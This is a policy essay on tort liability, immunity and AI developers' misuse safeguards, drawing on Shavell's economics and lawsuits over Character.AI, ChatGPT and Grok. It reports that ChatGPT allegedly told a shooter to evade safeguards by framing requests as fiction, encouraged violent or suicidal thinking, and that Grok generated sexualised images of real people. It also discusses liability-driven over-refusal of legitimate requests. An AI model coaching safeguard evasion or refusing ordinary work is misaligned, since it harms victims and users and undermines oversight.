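# Would immunity for AI model developers weaken investment in safeguards against misuse?

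## How liability affects what a developer spends on safeguards

Most people use AI models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for ordinary work, but a few use them to commit fraud, break into computers or plan violence. In the United States, a victim of such a crime may try to sue the developer as well as the criminal for compensation under tort law. Some lawmakers want to shield developers from some of these suits, either outright or if they meet certain conditions. Critics argue that the threat of a suit is one reason developers spend money on preventing misuse, and that immunity would weaken that incentive.

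Tort law is unusually important for AI models because little other law governs them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the advance regulation of these models "anemic" and expects the common law, which judges build up case by case, to govern their development until that changes. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says tort liability applies by default unless a statute explicitly says otherwise, and finds no such statute for software in general.

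### Misuse and the safeguards against it

Downstream misuse is harm done by a user or another third party who deliberately uses a model for a wrongful purpose, such as a swindler who has a model write ten thousand convincing fake letters from a bank. It differs from product failure, where a user asks in good faith about the dose of a medicine, for example, and the model gives a wrong answer. It also differs from harm by a developer's own agents, which are models that take many steps by themselves. If an agent that the company is running breaks into somebody's server, there is no outside wrongdoer to blame. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research institute RAND, similarly distinguishes models that inflict harm from models that people use to inflict it. The distinction matters in court because a misuse case always involves a guilty person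 other than the developer. According to Ramakrishnan, legislatures have so far acted mostly with harms like chatbot-induced suicides in mind, which are closer to product failure.

Developers have three main safeguards against misuse. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Monitoring means watching requests, outputs and accounts for signs of misuse and responding, for instance by closing an account. Under staged release, a developer first gives a new model to a limited or vetted group of users and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. Monitoring depends on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then monitor its use or withdraw it.

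### When a developer has to pay

Most American accident claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Judges seldom calculate like this, but they do weigh the risk against the burden of reducing it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, treats whether an AI developer's safeguards are "brittle" or robust as concrete proof of whether the developer met its duty of care.

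Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. American courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite, and argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

Product liability law mixes strict liability and negligence. A seller is strictly liable for a defective product, but whether a design is defective, meaning unreasonably dangerous, usually depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, still sees an advantage in product liability because the court examines the product and can leave aside the developer's internal practices, which are often opaque.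 In a misuse case, the alleged defect would be something like a missing filter that the developer could have added cheaply.

A developer's natural answer to any of these claims is that a criminal did the harm. Lawyers call the criminal's act an intervening cause or, if it cuts off the first party's liability, a superseding cause. Whether it does so depends largely on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected something of the kind. Courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law by leading scholars. According to the free textbook Open Casebook, the Restatement's second edition holds that a crime does not cut off liability if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if the likelihood of that crime was what made the conduct negligent. The third edition reaches much the same result. In a case about a taxi company and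 an injured rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted a lower court's statement that even a crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the principle with a case in which Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk, and Duncan runs somebody down. Almost everyone would agree that Owen was careless. It is less clear whether a developer is careless, because it knows that some users are criminals but usually knows nothing about the particular user who commits the crime. A claimant can therefore argue that the misuse was foreseeable, but that argument may not succeed. The claimant must also show that a better safeguard would have prevented the crime, which is hard if the criminal could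 have used another model.

### Kinds of protection from suit

Full immunity bars a class of lawsuits regardless of how much care the defendant took, so a developer with no safeguards would have the same protection as one with excellent safeguards.

Conditional immunity, often called a safe harbour, protects a firm only while it meets stated requirements. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on harms by AI agents, Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot", which firms receive in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

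A rebuttable presumption is weaker than immunity, because the court assumes that the firm took reasonable care only until the claimant proves otherwise. Claimants in ordinary negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the practical effect depends on how much more evidence they need to overcome the presumption. It changes little if the first contrary testimony is enough, but might work almost like immunity if only an internal document could overcome it.

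### The firm's calculation

In the standard economic account of liability, a firm or person can spend money to make an accident less likely (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm (the probability of an accident times the damage) is as small as possible. In one of Shavell's tables, an accident would do damage of 100. Its probability is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

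In Shavell's example, an injurer who faces no liability takes no care, because care costs money and brings the injurer no benefit. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm, so its total cost equals society's and it chooses moderate care. A negligence rule gives the same result if courts set the standard at moderate care, because the injurer can then spend 3 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing on care and expect to pay 15 in damages.

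AI developers fall between full liability and none, so the calculation needs one more number. Call it *s*, the private share of harm: the fraction of the expected harm from misuse that the developer itself ends up paying for, through courts, lost customers or penalties. A developer that spends *x* on safeguards, leaving expected harm of *H(x)*, then tries to minimise

*x* + *s* × *H(x)*.

Another dollar on safeguards is therefore worth spending for the developer only if it removes more than 1/*s* dollars of expected harm. That threshold is $2.50 at *s* = 0.4 and $10 at *s* = 0.1, compared with one dollar for society.

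With no lawsuits at all, the size of *s* depends partly on whether the victims are customers or strangers, a distinction Shavell draws. Customers who understand a product's risks treat them as part of its price and stop buying from a firm that skimps on safety, so a firm may take proper care even without liability. Strangers can't apply this pressure because they aren't buying the product. The victims of misuse are mostly strangers. A pensioner who gets a swindler's letter didn't choose the model that wrote it, and the swindler, who did, prefers weak safeguards. Some commercial pressure remains, since a bank or a hospital may not want to buy from a company with a reputation for helping criminals. But that pressure is indirect, and there is no reason to expect it to match the harm.

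### A worked example

Suppose a developer can choose no safeguards or one of three packages, A, B and C, each stronger and more expensive than the last. The numbers below, in millions of dollars, are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

| Package | Cost | Expected harm left | Total for society | Firm's total at *s* = 0.4 | Firm's total at *s* = 0.25 | Firm's total at *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
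| None | 0 | 400 | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| A | 10 | 200 | 210 | 90 | **60** | **30** |
| B | 40 | 100 | **140** | **80** | 65 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 170 | 128 | 117.5 | 107 |

B has the lowest total cost to society, at $140m. A developer that bears 0.4 of the harm also picks B, which costs it only $10m less than A. If 0.3 of that 0.4 came from court-imposed liability, full immunity granted by the legislature would cut the developer's share to 0.1, and it would switch to A. Its own expected costs would fall from $80m to $30m, but the expected harm would double from $100m to $200m and the total cost to society would rise to $210m.

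The developer does not drop its safeguards altogether, because Package A costs $10m and removes $20 of expected harm per dollar. That is worth it to any developer that bears more than a twentieth of the harm. Moving from A to B costs another $30m and removes another $100m of expected harm, or about $3.33 per dollar, so the developer does it only if *s* is above 0.3. Moving from B to C removes only 50 cents of harm per dollar, so it is not worth it to society or to any developer, even one that pays for all the harm.

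The effect of immunity therefore depends on the share of the harm the developer already bears. A developer that bears 0.25 of the harm is already below the switching point and picks A. If immunity lowers that share to 0.1, it still picks A, and victims lose their compensation without any change in the safeguards. So if a developer kept its basic refusals after a grant of immunity, that would not prove the immunity had done no damage. The spending most at risk is on the second layer, the expensive measures that catch what the cheap ones miss. Actual safeguards also come in finer steps than three packages, so there would be fewer starting points from which a fall in *s* leaves the safeguards unchanged.

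### Adding conditions

If the developer at *s* = 0.4 can get immunity by publishing a safety document, at a cost of $1m, it will publish the document and move down to A. Its total cost is then $31m ($1m for the document, $10m for the safeguards and $20m for its remaining share of the harm), compared with $80m without immunity. The expected harm is $200m, the same as under full immunity.

If instead the condition is the use of package B, confirmed by an audit that costs $5m, the developer pays 40 + 5 + 10 = $55m. This is still less than $80m, so it accepts and keeps B. Society's total cost is $145m, slightly higher than before because of the audit. The main change is that the victims now bear the $30m in losses that the courts would have made the developer pay.

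The same offer has a larger effect on the developer that started at 0.25. Without protection, it picks A and expects to pay $60m. With the audited condition, it can have B for $55m, so it accepts. Its safeguards improve and expected harm falls by half. A well-chosen condition can thus raise care above the level that liability in the courts produced, when that level was too low. But a developer will refuse the protection if the condition is too expensive. If the condition were package C, compliance would cost even the more exposed developer $112m, and it would decline the protection and stay with B.

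The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on how much it lowers claimants' chances of winning. If it halved them, the courts' part of the developer's share would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The total share would then be 0.25, and the developer would move from B to A, as it would under full immunity.

### When the developer cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance cannot cover the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this reduces the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, and how safe to make it, when an accident could cause billions of dollars in damage.

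Some misuse could be of that kind. Suppose that the $400m of expected harm in the table is a 1 percent chance of a $40bn disaster, which the safeguards make less likely, and that the developer has $4bn in assets and insurance. It can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so its private share cannot exceed 0.1, and it picks A even without immunity. For harms on that scale, immunity would weaken the incentive to take care much less, but keeping liability does not produce the right level of care either. The problem also affects small companies at much lower stakes. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on firms that sell legal help by AI, such companies probably do not take full account of the damage they may do to their users, because they know their funds are limited.

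Insurance is an incomplete remedy. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have borne, so that person has a good reason not to buy it. If a firm buys cover, its level of care depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, the cover makes the firm less careful. Other responses Shavell discusses include a minimum level of assets for anyone engaging in the activity, which he considers a blunt tool, and direct regulation, which works only as well as the regulator's knowledge allows.

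One argument for allowing lawsuits against developers is that the criminals who misuse their models often cannot pay damages. The threat of damages does little to restrain such people, so it can make sense to place liability on someone richer who has some control over their behaviour. Shavell makes this point about employers and their employees. Part of the reasoning also applies to a developer that runs its model on its own computers, because it can refuse users' requests or close their accounts, even though it does not employ them. The reasoning applies much less well to an open-weight model after release, because the developer could act only before the model was downloaded.

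### When nobody can trace the harm

A victim can sue only if they know whom to sue. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call an injurer who never ends up in court a "disappearing defendant", and discuss this problem alongside that of defendants who cannot pay. Misuse of AI is prone to this problem because a fraudulent letter carries no mark of the model that wrote it, and the swindler has good reason not to reveal which model it was.

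In the worked example, if victims could trace only half of the harm, the courts' part of the developer's share would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The developer's total share would then be 0.25, which is below the switching point even without immunity. Misuse that leaves logs, such as a long series of requests from one account, exposes a developer to much more liability than a single paragraph of persuasive text does. Immunity should therefore make the most difference to safeguards against traceable misuse.

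### The sharp edge of the negligence standard

The figures so far assume strict liability, under which the developer pays its share of the harm however much care it took. Under negligence, it owes claimants nothing once it takes reasonable care. Suppose courts set that standard at B, as Hand's formula would, because moving from A to B costs $30m and prevents $100m of harm. A developer that chooses B then bears only the 0.1 of the harm that comes from customers and penalties, and its total cost, including safeguards, is $50m. For a developer that would bear 0.4 of the harm under strict liability, the advantage of B over A grows from $10m to $40m.

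The developer at 0.25 now switches to B, because it would bear $60m with A and $50m with B. Immunity would therefore move it down to A. Shavell proves the general version for firms with limited assets. Under negligence, they start to take proper care at lower asset levels than under strict liability, because proper care frees them from liability entirely.

This assumes that courts put the edge in the right place. If they accepted A as reasonable care, even the developer at 0.4 would stop there, and immunity would have no effect on its safeguards. Shavell points out that a negligence rule encourages care only in the parts of a firm's conduct that enter the standard, and that courts find research and design decisions particularly hard to assess. A court can easily establish years later that a developer had a filter, but it will have more trouble working out how hard the developer looked for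 ways around it.

Liability may even discourage developers from looking for dangers. Shavell notes that a firm that begins to investigate a danger may create evidence that it could have done more. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers, but expects the threat of suits to deter them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed. Monitoring raises the same problem, because a developer whose staff flagged an account and left it open looks much more like Owen with the car keys than one that never checked. Unless courts treat the failure to check as negligent in itself, a developer is legally safer not checking.

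### Too much caution

Safeguards also get in the way of people with good reasons for asking. A nurse may need to know how much of a drug is fatal, and a security engineer may need working attack code to test a fix. When a model refuses such requests, it mainly hurts the user, and it hurts the developer only to the extent that customers leave.

Court errors push firms toward excessive care. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and is best for society, while high care costs 5 and hardly reduces accidents further. But courts mistake moderate care for no care a third of the time, and high care for no care only 5 percent of the time. Including expected liability, moderate care costs the firm 6.3 and high care 5.45, so the firm chooses high care. Shavell compares this to defensive medicine, where doctors order needless tests in case they are sued. For a developer, the equivalent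 would be a model that refuses too many requests. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* likewise warns that relying purely on liability can produce excessive caution when a technology is new and its effects are uncertain.

The table above omits the value of the help that safeguards deny to legitimate users, and including it can change which package is better for society. If package B deprived legitimate users of help worth $80m and package A deprived them of none, the total cost to society would be $220m for B and $210m for A. Immunity that moved the developer from B to A would then be an improvement. This is the best economic case for immunity, but it depends on the factual claim that the marginal safeguard blocks more good than harm. That may hold for some refusals, but it is much less plausible for safeguards such as closing the accounts of known fraudsters. Ramakrishnan prefers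 negligence to the alternatives partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

### Developers that sell to other businesses

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot, so several businesses could take precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to these chains of businesses to argue that a rule shielding any one of them from liability encourages that business to underinvest in prevention.

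*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes safety spending mathematically, in a setting where one upstream provider offers a model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as training data grows, with diminishing returns, and the provider's data is less useful to each firm than the firm's own. The safety properties covered include refusing to assist with misconduct, so the analysis applies to refusal training.

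In the basic version, only the downstream firms bear losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider faces neither liability nor reputational damage, much like a developer with full immunity. It still invests something, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and they will pay a higher fee. But bargaining gives the provider only part of that extra value, while it bears the whole cost of its own training. Tsoy therefore finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms would collectively gain from paying it to invest more, but they don't do so when they bargain over fees separately.

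This does not necessarily make the final products less safe. As long as downstream firms still do some safety training of their own, they make up exactly for what the provider leaves out. But this is inefficient, because every firm repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Much misuse also involves no downstream firm that could make up the shortfall, as when a swindler uses a developer's chatbot directly.

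An appendix then covers the case where the provider is liable. New liability has two opposite effects. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety training, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what everyone is willing to invest in it. The first effect is larger when training can remove most of the accident costs, and the second is larger when a large part of them would remain however much training the provider did. If the regulator instead splits existing liability between the provider and firms, investment does not change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

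The splitting result suggests that immunity for developers would be harmless if their business customers took over the liability and bargained about it, so that fees adjusted. The result depends on there being such a customer, so it does not apply when a law bars all claims over misuse, because then no one in the chain is liable. Leaving the liability with a user who is a criminal with no money has nearly the same effect.

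Tsoy's results also depend on the strong assumptions that the downstream firms are identical, that access to the model does not drive any of them out of the market, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The analysis covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it does not apply to the rare and enormous harms for which a developer would be judgment-proof.

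## Lawsuits against AI developers who have no immunity

Developers' potential losses in court are uncertain because most of the lawsuits are recent and few have produced a ruling. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 such suits against OpenAI by September 2026, including 30 new ones over a single school shooting. Many of the others concern users who harmed themselves, but they are relevant to misuse because the victims of violent users rely on the same legal arguments.

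Immunity from misuse claims would not affect every suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, is about break-ins by AI agents that acted without human direction.

### Does Section 230 already protect developers?

Section 230, a 1996 statute, might already give AI developers some of the protection that lawmakers are debating. It shields online services from liability for information supplied by "another information content provider", so someone defamed on Facebook can sue the author of the post but not Meta. Such a provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that chatbots fit this scheme badly. The user prompts the answer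 but doesn't write it, the developer builds the model but doesn't choose the words, and the model is not a legal person.

According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it would not protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that whether the statute protects a company depends on the technical design of its tool. For example, a tool that only quotes web pages passes on other people's information, while a model that composes new sentences helps create the information it provides.

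As of October 2025, no court had ruled on the question (Fortune, 2025). The closest decisions concern AI tools on social media platforms. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a court ruled in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The firm contrasts this with two rulings against Meta, in which the court thought the statute might not cover AI tools for improving advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the more recent Meta ruling came before any finding of fact and does not bind other courts.

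Developers have had little reason to make courts decide whether Section 230 covers model output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI could have invoked Section 230, but it argued instead that nobody could reasonably have read the output as a statement of fact. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Tran's explanation is that AI companies want to keep both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech, and could lose both if a court ruled that model output isn't speech. That is a guess about motive, and OpenAI may simply have had an easier way to win.

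Tran also writes that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. OpenAI did raise it as one of its defences in a suit over a teenager's suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, but a court does not have to rule on every defence a party pleads. If a higher court accepted the defence, developers would already have much of the immunity they are asking for, and a new statute would change their incentives less.

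### Claims about design: Garcia and Raine

Claimants have tried to avoid both shields by suing over product design. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), she alleged that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment barred her claims.

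Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead in May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, as quoted by AEI, a think tank whose commentator believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Conway decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue, so Tran overstates the ruling in describing the court as having cleanly resolved the matter as a design defect. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

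The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the model GPT-4o had discouraged him from seeking help and assisted with a suicide note, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had evaded its safety measures. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms of use that forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. Misuse in this sense covers much more than crimes against other people. If an immunity statute defined misuse as a breach of the developer's terms, developers could widen their own protection by adding prohibitions to those terms.

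In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raine case. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* in December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

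In one of the California suits, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court over his suicide, and Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge refused to pause that case while the state one proceeded. Immunity limited to harm from users' crimes might therefore block the suit by Adams's estate but not the one by Soelberg's, even though both concern the same conversations.

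### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April (Brumfiel 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Thirty more complaints followed in September, and the government of British Columbia has also sued.

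The case is unusual because OpenAI's monitoring initially worked. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The claimants allege that investigators who reviewed the conversations saw a credible threat and urged the company to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. The attacker opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

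The claimants therefore mainly fault how OpenAI handled the warning. The September complaints also allege that the public relations team overruled the investigators, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies. The claimants also call the ban meaningless because OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account, according to passages quoted by Futurism. In a separate claim about refusal training, the families say OpenAI designed GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them.

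OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing first that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the leading case on violent misuse may produce no American ruling on liability.

OpenAI also denies that it had any duty to warn. California requires psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and OpenAI says it has no such special duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In negligence law, a defendant with no duty to the victim is not liable, however foreseeable the attack was. The design claim might survive a ruling that OpenAI had no duty to warn, because it concerns ChatGPT's responses and not the company's failure to warn.

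So far, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has ruled on secrecy. On December 3, 2026, she refused to keep the attacker's conversations sealed as a whole but allowed narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). There is no settlement, and British Columbia's premier has accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

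### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

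The missing safeguard here would recognise the danger in the conversations and then refuse to answer or raise an alarm. This failure is harder to prove than the one alleged at Tumbler Ridge, where employees had already read the messages, because questions about guns or a crowded building can look ordinary until someone knows their purpose. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, which immunity from private suits would not necessarily stop.

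### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real women, and some of children, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15. She alleged that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there.

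The alleged defect is simpler than in the shooting cases. A request to undress a named person is clearly harmful in itself, so the developer doesn't have to guess the user's plans. Blocking such edits was evidently feasible, because xAI announced a block the day before St. Clair sued. The harm is also easy to trace, since Grok's account published the images.

### What the companies changed, and when

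The table sets the main public changes against the first suit over the same kind of harm, counting only American suits.

| Date | Company | Change | Earlier pressure | Before or after the suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Safety measures for teenagers | Garcia's suit in October | After |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raine suit and press coverage in August | After |
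| October 2025 | Character.AI | Announcement of an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Several suits and a federal inquiry | After |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, to apply stricter settings to likely minors | The Raine suit, later suits and the same inquiry | After |
| January 9, 2026 | xAI | Image generation on X only for paying users | Press coverage and public complaints | Before |
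| January 14, 2026 | xAI | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Press coverage and a British regulator's investigation | Before |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Broader criteria for police referral and better detection of returning banned users | The Tumbler Ridge shooting, press coverage and pressure from Canadian ministers | Before |

techyes' *Character.ai responds to a wrongful death lawsuit aimed at its chatbots* describes the first of these changes. In some cases the company responded very quickly. OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued, as Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, reported. When the Tumbler Ridge families sued in April, OpenAI said it had already strengthened its threat assessment and its detection of repeat offenders, according to Jones and Novak Jones.

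A change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. The same death can lead to a lawsuit, newspaper articles and an official inquiry within weeks, and any of these might persuade a company to act. The parental controls closely match the Raines' complaint, but reporters and legislators were also asking how a 16-year-old could have had such conversations. A good test would compare two developers with equally bad publicity, only one of which could be sued, but none of these cases allows that comparison.

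Liability could also have caused changes that a developer made before it was sued. In the model in the previous section, a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay, so it may act before anyone files a suit. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's lawyers almost certainly expected claims.

Still, the order of events is evidence against the strongest version of the case for liability, in which developers act only when someone sues. Tumbler Ridge and Grok are the two episodes closest to deliberate misuse in which a company announced specific changes, and in both the company did so after public and government pressure but before the first American suit. Some of that pressure would continue under immunity, but it may be much weaker for ordinary fraud, because its victims rarely make the news.

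The sequence also shows the limits of liability as a deterrent. No statute clearly protected xAI or OpenAI before these episodes, yet the possibility of damages did not lead either company to adopt its later safeguards in time. They may have underestimated the danger or thought they were unlikely to lose in court. The dates don't show which explanation is right, how much the companies spent, or whether the new safeguards work.

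Lawsuits can also create publicity. The September complaints made public the claims about who overruled OpenAI's investigators, and Corley's order opened much of the chat record to inspection. But reporters had already found out a lot without the courts. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the internal debate about calling the police before the American suits began, as noted in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

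### Whether liability rewards the wrong precautions

Exposure to lawsuits could also push developers toward precautions that look good in court but do little for safety. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues opposed both broad immunity and broad liability, and urged courts to consider which technical designs their rulings would encourage. Their analysis covers disclaimers and the defendant's state of mind, both of which can affect whether a claim succeeds, so a developer might protect itself by adding more warnings or by learning less about its users.

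The two shooting cases illustrate how monitoring can add to a developer's legal exposure. The Tumbler Ridge claimants have a strong negligence argument because OpenAI looked for violent users, found one and had people read her messages. In the Florida case, the company can say that it did not know of the danger. Courts could reduce this difference in exposure by giving developers credit for responding reasonably to a warning.

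After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said it would look harder for returning users and refer more cases to the police. It has not publicly chosen to monitor less. But Canadian ministers were pressing it to do more, and a company without that pressure might choose differently. OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed also suggests that detailed records can expose a company to legal and reputational harm.

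There is better evidence that warnings help a developer in court, but mainly against its own users. In *Walters*, the judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, partly because of its warnings that it could make mistakes. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* likewise relies on terms that the user was supposed to have accepted. The students at Tumbler Ridge had accepted no terms and seen no warning. Because the victims of downstream misuse are mostly strangers to the developer, adding another disclaimer should help it much less in those cases.

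Some recent suits also give developers an incentive to change what they say about safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so in October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A company can respond to that charge by making its product safer or by promising less. Semafor reported that OpenAI admitted, around the time of the Raine suit, that its safeguards could "become less reliable in long interactions". The admission gave users useful information, but it also gave future claimants evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness.

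Refusals have become evidence too. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures show that the safeguards had some effect, but the number of refusals matters less than what the safeguards failed to block. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional. If judges gave much weight to the number of refusals, developers could improve their legal position by refusing harmless requests more often, without fixing that weakness.

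The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted by Brumfiel, worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. The Tumbler Ridge record contains one example of a safeguard driving a user away, but that user was the attacker. According to OpenAI, she complained about the new model after a series of safety-oriented replies and said she would switch to another AI tool. IT之家 reports the company's claim that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. The drop reduced OpenAI's part in her planning, but it would not have reduced the danger if another developer's model gave her the same help. Neither side in these suits has much reason to count the legitimate users who received similar refusals, so the cases cannot show how often liability makes a model too cautious.

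## Internet platforms shielded without conditions

AI developers have been defending suits like these for only about two years. Section 230, a federal law, has shielded internet platforms from suits over their users' conduct since 1996, so there is a much longer record of what platforms do when victims can't sue them. Both sides of the AI debate also mention Section 230 more than any other precedent.

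### The problem Congress was solving

Two early decisions gave online services a reason not to look at what their users wrote. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe like a newsstand, which is liable for a libel only if it knows or has reason to know of it. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont later sued another service, Prodigy, over messages posted on Prodigy's boards. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to delete messages that broke its guidelines. In 1995 a New York court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and so liable for libels it had never seen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the court stressed that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to control content had exposed it to greater liability.

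CompuServe was therefore safer in court than Prodigy because it did less.

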